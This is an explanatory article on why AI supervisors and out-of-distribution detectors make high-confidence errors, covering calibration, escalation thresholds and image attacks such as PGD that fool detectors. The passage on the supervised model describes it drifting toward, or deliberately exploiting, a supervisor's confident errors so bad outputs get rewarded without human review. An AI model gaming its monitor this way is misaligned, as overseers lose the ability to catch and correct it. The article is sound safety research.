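# Confident errors by AI supervisors on adversarial inputs

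## What is an AI supervisor's uncertainty flag supposed to catch?

An AI supervisor is an AI system that judges the outputs of another AI system, the supervised model. Developers use its judgments to train the supervised model and, after release, to decide whether an answer or action may go ahead. Because supervisors make mistakes, developers often have them attach a confidence score to each verdict and send low-scoring cases to a person. This can catch a mistake only if the supervisor gave it a low score. A wrong verdict with a high score isn't flagged, and everything downstream treats it as correct.

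### Accept or escalate

The arrangement works in four steps.

1. The supervised model produces an output: an answer, a piece of code, an action it proposes to take.
2. The supervisor returns a verdict on it (acceptable or not, say, or "answer A is better than answer B") and a confidence score.
3. A program compares the score with a threshold that the developer fixed beforehand.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the system accepts the verdict. If it falls short, that raises an uncertainty flag and the case goes to a human or to a stronger judge, which is called escalation.

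A confident error is a wrong verdict whose score reaches the threshold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "silent" failure. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to answer, to work by Chow in 1957.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, built a current version. They put a cheap, fast judge called JEV in front of GPT-6 Astra, a large reasoning model from OpenAI. JEV cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about 12 dollars. On 1,610 pairs of answers that the researchers had kept aside for testing, the system escalated 31% of pairs to GPT-6, and its final verdicts were 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6's alone, at 41% of the fee. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*,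 add a stage in between: an unsure judge searches the web and judges again, and only if it is still unsure does it abstain and mark the case for human review. (No human reviewed anything in their experiments. They simply left those cases out of the automated evaluation.)

An uncertainty flag is useful because human time is scarce. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human supervision does not scale easily when an agent acts faster than a person can check its work, or works outside the checker's expertise. The AI judge should therefore settle the cases it is competent to judge and leave the rest to people.

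Where to put the threshold is then a question of costs. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) sets it up with an error cost $c_w$, a labour cost $c_\ell$ for each escalation, and an estimated probability $\hat{p}$ that the decision is right. Accepting costs $(1-\hat{p})\,c_w$ on average and escalating costs $c_\ell$, so if the human always gets it right, escalation pays whenever

$$\hat{p} < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

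If an error counts ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.9. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) also weighs errors against reviews in content moderation.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and they make more when they are tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a finite budget and finds that safety peaks when only some actions are escalated, so a guard that sends a person five hundred actions a day can do worse than one that sends five. This result comes from a model of reviewers, not a study of real ones, but the paper also measured how far people agree about which actions are risky. Agreement on 125 actions was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A developer worried about confident errors therefore cannot eliminate them just by raising the threshold so that more actions go to a person.

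### Where the confidence score comes from

A neural network classifier ends with one raw score, or logit, for each possible label. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the usual confidence score is the largest of them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_k p_k.$$

With two labels, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and logits of 4 and 1, the confidence is about 0.95. The formula uses only the gap between the logits, not whether the verdict is true, so someone has to check whether the result can be read as the probability that the verdict is correct. Developers also need to check other scores they can get from a language-model judge, such as the confidence it states in words or numbers when asked, or how often its verdicts agree when it is given the same case several times.

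The check is called calibration. In the definition of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

so that out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. To measure the shortfall they sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. This is the expected calibration error.

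"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" showed that the networks of the time were badly overconfident, and that a simple method called temperature scaling corrected much of this. The method divides all the logits by a single number $T$, which the developer fits on held-out labelled data. With $T = 2$, the verdict above drops from 0.95 to about 0.82, low enough to trigger a flag at a threshold of 0.9. For one 110-layer image classifier, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

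Temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a constant $T$, never changes which label ranks highest. With only two labels, it also keeps cases in the same order of confidence, so a wrong verdict that was among the supervisor's most confident remains so after scaling. The method also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the data for fitting and testing come from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier large comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse when the distribution shifted.

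### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose a supervisor judges 10,000 outputs with a confidence threshold of 0.9. It accepts 8,000 of its verdicts and escalates the other 2,000. If 2% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, it has made 160 confident errors.

A system's coverage is the share of cases it decides by itself, here 80%. Its selective risk is its error rate on those cases, here 160 out of 8,000, or 2%. Traub and colleagues also use a "generalized risk", which divides the same errors by all 10,000 cases and comes to 1.6%. A system can lower its selective risk by deciding fewer cases itself. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied a softmax threshold to a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier's error rate was 4.9% at 96% coverage and 0.9% at 79% coverage.

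Both figures depend on where the threshold sits, so researchers often want a measure of the score itself. The two most common ones are:

- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- **AURC**, the area under the risk-coverage curve, $\int_0^1 R(\varphi)\,d\varphi$, where $R(\varphi)$ is the selective risk at coverage $\varphi$. It amounts to the average selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. A system that escalates cases in random order gets an AURC equal to its overall error rate, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses as its baseline.

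AUROC measures only how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, so it can be high even when the wrong answers get far too much confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for a classifier whose wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.80. Traub and colleagues object that another metric, AURC, puts too much weight on high-confidence failures, and they propose a replacement based on the generalized risk. Their objection is fair for comparing methods in general, but someone who mainly worries about confident errors may not mind the extra weight.

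### Calibration is a statement about averages

If the 8,000 accepted verdicts had an average confidence of 0.98, the supervisor would look well calibrated on them, because the 160 errors leave 98% of the verdicts correct.

A calibrated confidence figure holds only for a particular mix of outputs. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, and 60% of them have cancer. But the group may consist of one subgroup in which everybody has cancer and another in which only 20% do, so that 0.6 is the wrong risk for every person in it. Researchers have tried to tighten the definition of calibration so that it holds for every subgroup an efficient procedure can pick out, but a guarantee for each individual case is in general impossible.

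Now apply this to the supervisor. Let some share of the supervised model's outputs be like the 160 that fooled it, and let the rest keep the old mix. Out of every 10,000 outputs:

| Share of outputs like the 160 | Accepted | Confident errors | Selective risk | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 8,000 | 160 | 2% | 2,000 |
| one tenth | 8,200 | 1,144 | 14% | 1,800 |
| one half | 9,000 | 5,080 | 56% | 1,000 |
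| all | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, the supervisor is always wrong and never raises a flag, so the human reviewers' queue gets shorter. The supervisor's parameters have not changed, and it is as well calibrated on the original mix of inputs as before.

The table is based on the assumption that a model could produce more outputs like the 160. If the errors came from random noise in the supervisor, the same output might pass once and fail the next time, and a model would have no consistent weakness to exploit. A fixed network run without randomness gives the same verdict on the same output every time, so at least the 160 would pass again. How far the weakness extends to similar outputs has to be tested by experiment.

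### Unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs

A supervisor can have a second kind of flag that serves the same purpose but depends on the input and not on the verdict. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the model's training data, and an OOD detector is a scoring function with a threshold that labels inputs familiar or unfamiliar. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), uses the standard case of a self-driving car that hands control to the driver when it meets a scene absent from its training data.

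An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered, by optimisation, to make a model err. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector will not necessarily catch such inputs. A survey by Yang and colleagues distinguishes two ways an input can differ from the training data. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the training data did not contain, such as a selfie sent to a food classifier. In covariate shift, the possible labels stay the same but the inputs look different. OOD detection mainly targets semantic shift, and the survey lists adversarial examples under covariate shift. A bad answer to an ordinary question may not involve a new class for the detector to find.

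An attacker's options depend on what they know about the model. In the usual terms, which Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) use in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, a white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and see the labels it returns. Galil and El-Yaniv also calculate a theoretical worst case for confidence scores. If an image classifier made its usual number of mistakes but ranked every mistake above every correct answer in confidence, a user who kept only the most confident 22% of predictions would find that all of them were wrong.

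### Chance, attackers and the supervised model itself

Confident errors can arise by chance, as the 160 in the example did. Nobody looked for them, and an imperfect judge will make some over many cases. A developer can manage these errors by having people label a sample of accepted verdicts, estimating the error rate and adjusting the threshold. The estimate will hold as long as the outputs keep coming from the same source. With suitable sample sizes, this method gives a formal guarantee on accepted verdicts.

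An outside attacker can also cause confident errors by altering the inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv imagine a lender that approves loans only where its model is most confident, and a saboteur who wants it to lend to people who will default. Most of the evidence on such attackers comes from image classifiers, which are useful test cases because the correct label is known and an attacker can change the pixels slightly without changing what the picture shows. But they differ greatly from a language model grading an essay or a proposed action, so any claim about how much of the evidence applies to such a model needs its own argument.

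The remaining source of adversarial inputs is the supervised model, which is the one at issue in AI oversight. The supervisor reads this model's outputs, and they can drift toward the supervisor's errors without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, whether they score well because they are good or because the supervisor misjudges them. An uncertainty flag would interrupt this if the supervisor had low confidence when it misjudged an output. When the supervisor is confidently wrong, the output earns its full reward and no human sees it. Training gives the model something close to black-box access to the supervisor, since every output it tries gets a score. The model could also exploit the supervisor's errors deliberately, if it were capable enough to predict the supervisor's verdicts and had a reason to want a bad output accepted.

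*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that when training against a judge appears to remove a bad behaviour, the policy may have become aligned, or it may have learned to behave badly in a way the judge can no longer detect. The paper therefore recommends, as a general rule, checking a model with different techniques from those used to train it. It also says that a monitor matters most in rare or shifted situations, because training has already made the model behave well in common ones. A calibration sample is least likely to contain these rare or shifted situations.

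So a developer who sets the threshold on labelled outputs from last month's policy learns the error rate only for that policy. This month's policy has had more training against the same supervisor, and the developer can't tell from the number of flags whether that training moved it toward the 160. In the table above, flags become rarer as errors increase.

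## Why are neural networks confident on inputs unlike their training data?

Softmax scores always add up to 1, so a network that recognises handwritten digits must divide its confidence among the ten digits even when the input is a photograph of a shoe. If it assigned 0.1 to each digit, any sensible confidence threshold would flag the input. In 2014, researchers found that image classifiers often assign nearly all their confidence to one label instead.

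### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for pictures that two classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet, would label with high confidence. LeNet reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The algorithm stored the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked a stored picture, altered it at random, and ran the result through the classifier. The new picture replaced the stored one in any class where it received a higher confidence score, whether or not it looked like the object.

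"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" tested two ways of evolving pictures to fool a classifier. In one, every pixel varied independently, which gives something like television static. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which gives stripes, symmetry and repeated motifs. Both soon produced unrecognisable pictures that LeNet labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static: after 20,000 generations the median confidence across classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had a picture scoring 99% or more. With patterned pictures, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

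Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures. Many of the results contain a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". That was enough for a confident classification, because a feature only has to separate baseballs from the other 999 classes. The researchers suggest that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. The classifier can be highly confident about a picture deep inside that region even if the picture resembles none of those examples.

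"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" also reports attempts to prevent fooling by adding fooling images to the training data under their own label. On digits, fifteen rounds of this made no difference, since an evolutionary algorithm still found new fooling images every time. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made by people with the same kind of pattern generator, under the new label. It had learned to recognise the generator's style, which didn't help against pictures made some other way. Averaging the scores of three networks with different architectures didn't prevent fooling either, as evolved images still reached 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

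### Small changes that add up

All that evolution may have been unnecessary. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 images of pure random noise to a digit classifier. On 98.35% of them it gave some digit a probability above 0.5, and its average confidence on these mistakes was 92.8%. (Nearly half of the mistakes were 5s, and none were 8s.)

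Their main subject was adversarial inputs made by changing a normal image very slightly. The popular explanation at the time was that deep networks are wildly non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are too linear. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs, and let an attacker change each input by at most $\epsilon$. If every change pushes the sum the same way, the sum grows by

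$$\epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the shift is 0.1 for 100 inputs. For the 150,000 or so numbers in a small colour photograph it is 150, and no single pixel has changed more than before. Random changes mostly cancel out, which is why ordinary camera noise does little harm.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test on images of digits, with each pixel changed by up to a quarter of the brightness range. A classifier that normally got about 1% of digits wrong got 89.4% of the altered ones wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% on its mistakes. Training on altered digits brought that error rate down to 17.9%. The remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%, so rejecting answers with confidence below, say, 80% would have missed many of them.

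Later evidence weakens the linear explanation, which assumes that the network behaves like one linear function near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered version usually lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the attacker's direction than along a random one. So $\epsilon m n$ is at best a rough guide to what happens inside a deep network, even though the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from it works. Far from the training data, however, a linear argument holds exactly.

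### The ReLU theorem

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise affine. Its input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside region $l$ the logits are $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, for a fixed matrix $V^l$ and vector $a^l$.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what this implies for confidence. Suppose that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Multiply an input $x$ by a factor $\alpha$, and write $p_k(\alpha x)$ for the softmax confidence in class $k$ at the scaled input. Then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ with

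$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \text{ grows without limit.}$$

In other words, pick almost any direction and keep going, and the classifier becomes certain of something.

The proof follows the ray $\alpha x$ as $\alpha$ grows. Because the regions are convex, the ray can't return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one. Let $t$ be that region and $v_k$ be row $k$ of its matrix. Within region $t$, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, which is a straight line in $\alpha$. Because the rows differ, one class has the steepest line for almost every $x$. Its lead over every other class grows linearly with $\alpha$, so its softmax confidence approaches 1.

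For two classes with a logit gap of $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.5\alpha})$:

| Scale factor $\alpha$ | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ halves the gap, so the classifier reaches 0.993 at a factor of 20 instead of 10. The classifier still becomes just as confident, but further from the training data. Hein and colleagues make the same point about temperature scaling in general, and add that a reject option won't catch these inputs either.

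The researchers find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating the condition on the rows, unless its output is constant. A more serious limit is that the theorem concerns inputs scaled up without bound, while pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The researchers therefore measured how much they had to scale up random noise before a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers forced those values back into it, the classifiers trained in the ordinary way still had confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images. For classifiers that the researchers had trained to be unsure about noise, that share ranged from zero to about half.

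Unscaled noise was less of a problem. The digit classifier's average confidence was 0.46 on this noise and 0.99 on real digits, so a confidence threshold would have separated the two easily. The CIFAR-10 classifier's averages were much closer, at 0.83 on noise and 0.95 on real images, so a threshold would have worked less well. Within the range of valid images, then, confidence on meaningless inputs varies by network, and the theorem can't be used to predict it.

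The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of classifier. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from distances to the training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{ki}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}.$$

When an input is far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a confidence of about $1/K$. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried a simple RBF network, it made no errors on random noise. It was wrong on 55.4% of digits altered by an attacker, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%. A supervisor like that would judge poorly but would be excellent at signalling its uncertainty.

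Radial basis function networks generalise badly, because a digit shifted slightly to one side is already far from similar training examples. The deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried either failed to resist attack or failed to fit their training data. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can remove overconfidence far from the training data. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein later built a classifier that provably avoids it (*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, 2021).

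### Density models

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and adds an OOD detector built from a density model. The density model learns $p(x)$, roughly how likely the training source is to produce inputs like $x$, and the system ignores the classifier's confidence whenever $p(x)$ is low. The machine-learning researcher Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994. Nguyen and colleagues also suggested it as a remedy for fooling images, but they thought the density models available in 2014 were too weak to test it.

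Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues ran the test once better models existed, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Their main model, Glow, turns an image into a vector of random-looking numbers through reversible steps, so the image's density can be computed exactly. They report the density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | New images from the same dataset | Unfamiliar images |
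|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

In both cases the model rates the unfamiliar images as more likely. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of about 1.075 bits on each adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A density threshold would therefore reject the familiar images of dogs and trucks before the unfamiliar images of house numbers. The same reversal appeared in two other families of density model, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. The most likely images of all were blank ones in a single colour.

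The reversal goes one way only. A Glow model trained on house numbers does not prefer animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the pixel values. Write $p^*$ for the training source and $q$ for the unfamiliar one. If both have the same average image $x_0$, then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\},$$

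where $\Sigma$ is the covariance, the spread around the average. For a simplified version of Glow they show that the curvature term is negative whatever the model's parameters. If the unfamiliar images vary less than the training images, the right-hand side is positive and they get the higher likelihood. House numbers have nearly the same average as CIFAR-10 images and a smaller variance. The researchers could even raise an image's likelihood just by making it greyer.

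An input can have high probability density even when the source is very unlikely to produce anything near it. For example, if 3,072 independent standard normal numbers are treated as the coordinates of a point, that point will almost always be about 55 from zero. The density at zero is $e^{1536}$ times higher than at a typical draw, but draws essentially never land near zero because that region has so little volume.

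*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) relies on the distinction between density and probability, which is density times volume. Simple images vary in fewer independent ways than complex ones, so a generative model can assign very high density to the thin region where they lie and still give that region almost no probability. This is consistent with models trained on complex images assigning high density to simple ones, but not the reverse, and with these models never generating the unfamiliar images to which they assign such high density. The paper's detector accepts an input only if both the density and the model's local number of dimensions around it are large. It matched or beat the best earlier detectors that used the same models.

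*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists other corrections that have been tried. One divides the density by that of a second model standing in for unfamiliar data, but *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) notes that this requires guessing what the unfamiliar data will look like. Another trains several density models and penalises inputs on which they disagree, which takes a lot of computation, according to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026). Correcting for how simple an image is doesn't help when familiar and unfamiliar images are equally complex, according to *Resultant* (2024), which still calls the basic cause of the failure unresolved.

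Even modern image generators can assign high probability density to images unlike their training data. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched diffusion models for their highest-density images and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Raw density therefore can't reliably show whether an input resembles the training data. Corrected versions of this check have mostly been tested on ordinary datasets, not on inputs optimised to fool them.

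### From images to text

A language-model supervisor reads text, and the ReLU theorem does not apply to it as it stands. Nobody can multiply a paragraph by 20. Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a model accepts only so many at once, so there is no ray to follow to infinity. The adding-up argument needs adjusting as well, since an attacker can replace a word but can't change every word by 1%. (A supervisor that also reads screenshots does take in pixels, and for those the argument holds as before.)

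Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, rescale their internal activations at every layer. If the last rescaling limits the activation vector $h$ to a length of at most $R$, and the logit of label $k$ is $w_k^\top h$, then the gap between the logits of labels $a$ and $b$ can't exceed $R\,\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert$. This keeps confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, but it can still get very close. With two labels, a gap of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995, and if $R = 64$ and $\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert = 0.5$, the bound allows a gap of 32.

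What does carry over is more general than the theorem. Standard training adjusts a classifier to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

an average over the $N$ training examples. Inputs outside that list don't appear in the formula. The confidence a model gives them is a side effect of its architecture and of whichever features happened to separate the training labels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-or-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an aeroplane because the aeroplane has some feature that tells cats from dogs. They also trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured how far the network's internal features were from those of the training images had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network had never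 needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

A large language model has read a very wide range of text, but a judge has usually learned its verdicts from a much narrower set of labelled answers. Li, Lu and their co-authors also argue that bigger models and more data leave the mismatch in place, because the training objective still rewards choosing the best-fitting label, not detecting whether the input resembles the training data. If the sound proofs in a judge's training data were mostly tidy and the faulty ones mostly messy, training did little to teach it to doubt a tidy proof with a false step in the middle.

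None of this proves that such a judge would be confident about the tidy proof. Hein and colleagues showed that ReLU networks typically become highly confident far from their training data, but no comparable theorem covers a transformer reading an unusual answer. Its training doesn't determine whether the score for that answer will be high or low.

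## Do out-of-distribution detectors work on inputs chosen to fool them?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors mostly fail on inputs chosen to fool them, at least for images. They catch a good share of unfamiliar images that nobody has tampered with. But if an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the detector's score, changing every pixel by a few brightness levels is usually enough to get an unfamiliar image accepted as familiar. Some detectors look much better when the attacker targets only the classifier, so it matters a lot whether an experiment attacked the classifier or the detector.

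### What the detectors measure

An OOD detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$, with higher scores for more familiar inputs. It flags inputs that score below a threshold, which researchers usually set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

Several popular scores come from the classifier's output. Maximum softmax probability is the simplest. It is the usual confidence score, put to a second use. ODIN starts from the same number and makes two changes, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, describe. It applies temperature scaling with a very large $T$ (1,000 in their experiments), and it nudges the input slightly in the direction that raises the confidence. Familiar inputs tend to gain more from the nudge than unfamiliar ones. The energy score is

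$$S(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k},$$

which keeps some information that the softmax throws away. Logits of 4 and 1 give the same softmax confidence as logits of 14 and 11, namely 0.95, but the energy scores are about 4 and 14.

Other detectors use the network's features, the internal activations from which it computes its output. The Mahalanobis detector works out the average feature vector $\mu_c$ for each class in the training data and the covariance $\Sigma$ around those averages. It then measures how far the new input's features $h(x)$ are from the nearest class:

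$$S(x) = \max_c \, -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

$\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. The full version combines such scores from several layers. Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance from $h(x)$ to the closest training examples, without using class averages.

Activation shaping changes the features before the network computes an output score from them. One such method, ReAct, caps very large activations, which are more common on unfamiliar inputs (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026, *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*). Another, ASH, removes some activations and rescales the rest.

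All these scores depend on the same network that classifies the input. If many tiny pixel changes can together change the label, they can also change the detector score.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Suppose a car's software recognises traffic signs, and the camera sees a mailbox. An attacker who wants the mailbox to pass as familiar looks for a perturbation $\delta$, a small change to the image, that solves

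$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} S(x + \delta).$$

Under the constraint, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Digital images usually have 256 brightness levels, so $\epsilon = 1/255$ allows a change of one level, which nobody would notice. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an image of a mailbox gets past the detector, and the classifier, which has to choose one of the labels it was trained on, labels it a stop sign.

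The standard way to search for $\delta$ is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes whether each pixel should get brighter or darker to improve the objective, changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction, limits each pixel's total change to $\epsilon$, and repeats.

The attack also works in reverse. Starting from a familiar input, the attacker minimises $S(x+\delta)$ so that the detector rejects it. If the input is a real stop sign, the car doesn't stop. In a system that escalates unfamiliar cases to people, this would be an easy way to use up reviewers' limited attention. If a detector flags 5% of 10,000 familiar outputs, reviewers have 500 false alarms to check. If an attacker pushes 2,000 of the 10,000 below the threshold, reviewers have 2,400.

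### Unfamiliar images with high confidence

An attacker doesn't need a special method to fool detectors based on softmax confidence, because an attack that makes the classifier very confident in a chosen label also raises the detector's score. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Better the Devil you Know* on two detectors for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They used ODIN and a "confidence-calibrated" classifier, which is trained to spread its confidence evenly over all classes on synthetic images from outside the training data.

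The researchers took images from five unfamiliar sources, picked a random CIFAR-10 label for each image, and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the classifier choose that label. They set both detectors to accept 95% of real CIFAR-10 images. Before the attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of the images from every source, and the calibrated classifier caught 83.5% of the ImageNet photographs and 88.3% of those from VOC12, another photograph collection. With each pixel changed by up to 16 levels out of 255, the detectors missed these shares:

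| Source of the altered images | Missed by ODIN | Missed by the calibrated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Photographs from the internet | 98.7% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 4.2% | 21.9% |

The calibrated classifier was fooled less often, but its errors were highly confident. At half the perturbation size, it still accepted 47.1% of the VOC12 images, with an average confidence of 0.99. The same type of network had an average confidence of 0.94 on ordinary test images that it classified correctly. A stricter confidence threshold would therefore have rejected ordinary images before many of the adversarial ones.

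The low miss rates in the table don't show that a detector is safe. ODIN missed only 4.2% of the altered noise on one type of network, but close to 100% when Sehwag and colleagues switched to another. The calibrated classifier's miss rate stayed well below 100% even when they removed the limit on pixel changes, but they suspect that the network's gradients gave the search little useful information. If so, 47.5% is only what this search achieved, and one that relies less on gradients might produce a higher miss rate, though they didn't run one.

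They also tested a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on images altered to fool it. Attacks that started from CIFAR-10 images produced the attacker's chosen label 22.9% of the time. Attacks that started from random noise succeeded 87.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.86. The training had used altered versions of familiar images, and it gave little protection beyond them.

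### Attacking the score in both directions

Chen and colleagues attacked the detector scores themselves, and they altered familiar and unfamiliar images alike. Their budget was tiny. The attack ran for ten steps and could change each pixel by one brightness level. They tested the softmax, ODIN and Mahalanobis scores, as well as Outlier Exposure, a method that trains the network to give flat, undecided outputs on a large collection of other images. The results for CIFAR-10, averaged over six sources of unfamiliar images, were:

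| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Unfamiliar images accepted, before | Unfamiliar images accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.92 | 0.10 | 52% | over 99.9% |
| ODIN | 0.94 | 0.28 | 26% | 93% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.89 | 0.33 | 31% | 90% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.99 | 0.25 | 4% | over 99.9% |

An AUROC of 0.10 means the attack nearly reversed the ranking. Outlier Exposure was the best of the four before the attack but accepted almost everything afterwards, so performance on unmodified images did not predict performance under attack.

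These figures are worse than those for ODIN in the earlier experiment because the attack shifted the scores of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. The acceptance rates assume a threshold that lets 95% of the familiar images through. When the attack lowers the familiar images' scores, that threshold has to drop too, and more unfamiliar images pass. An attacker who controls only the unfamiliar inputs would face the original threshold.

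The dataset also matters. On a set of traffic signs, the same attack lowered the AUROC of the softmax score from 0.98 to 0.73, and that of Outlier Exposure only from 0.999 to 0.96. Traffic signs look very different from the photographs and textures on the other side of that comparison, which may be why a single brightness level didn't reverse the order. It was still enough to make the Mahalanobis detector accept every unfamiliar image at the 95% threshold, up from 1.3%. (Chen and colleagues' own remedy, called ALOE, trains on altered images of both kinds and recovers much of the loss on CIFAR-10.)

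Stoica and colleagues separated the two directions. They ran 40 steps of PGD either to lower the scores of familiar images or to raise the scores of unfamiliar ones. For the softmax score on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell as follows:

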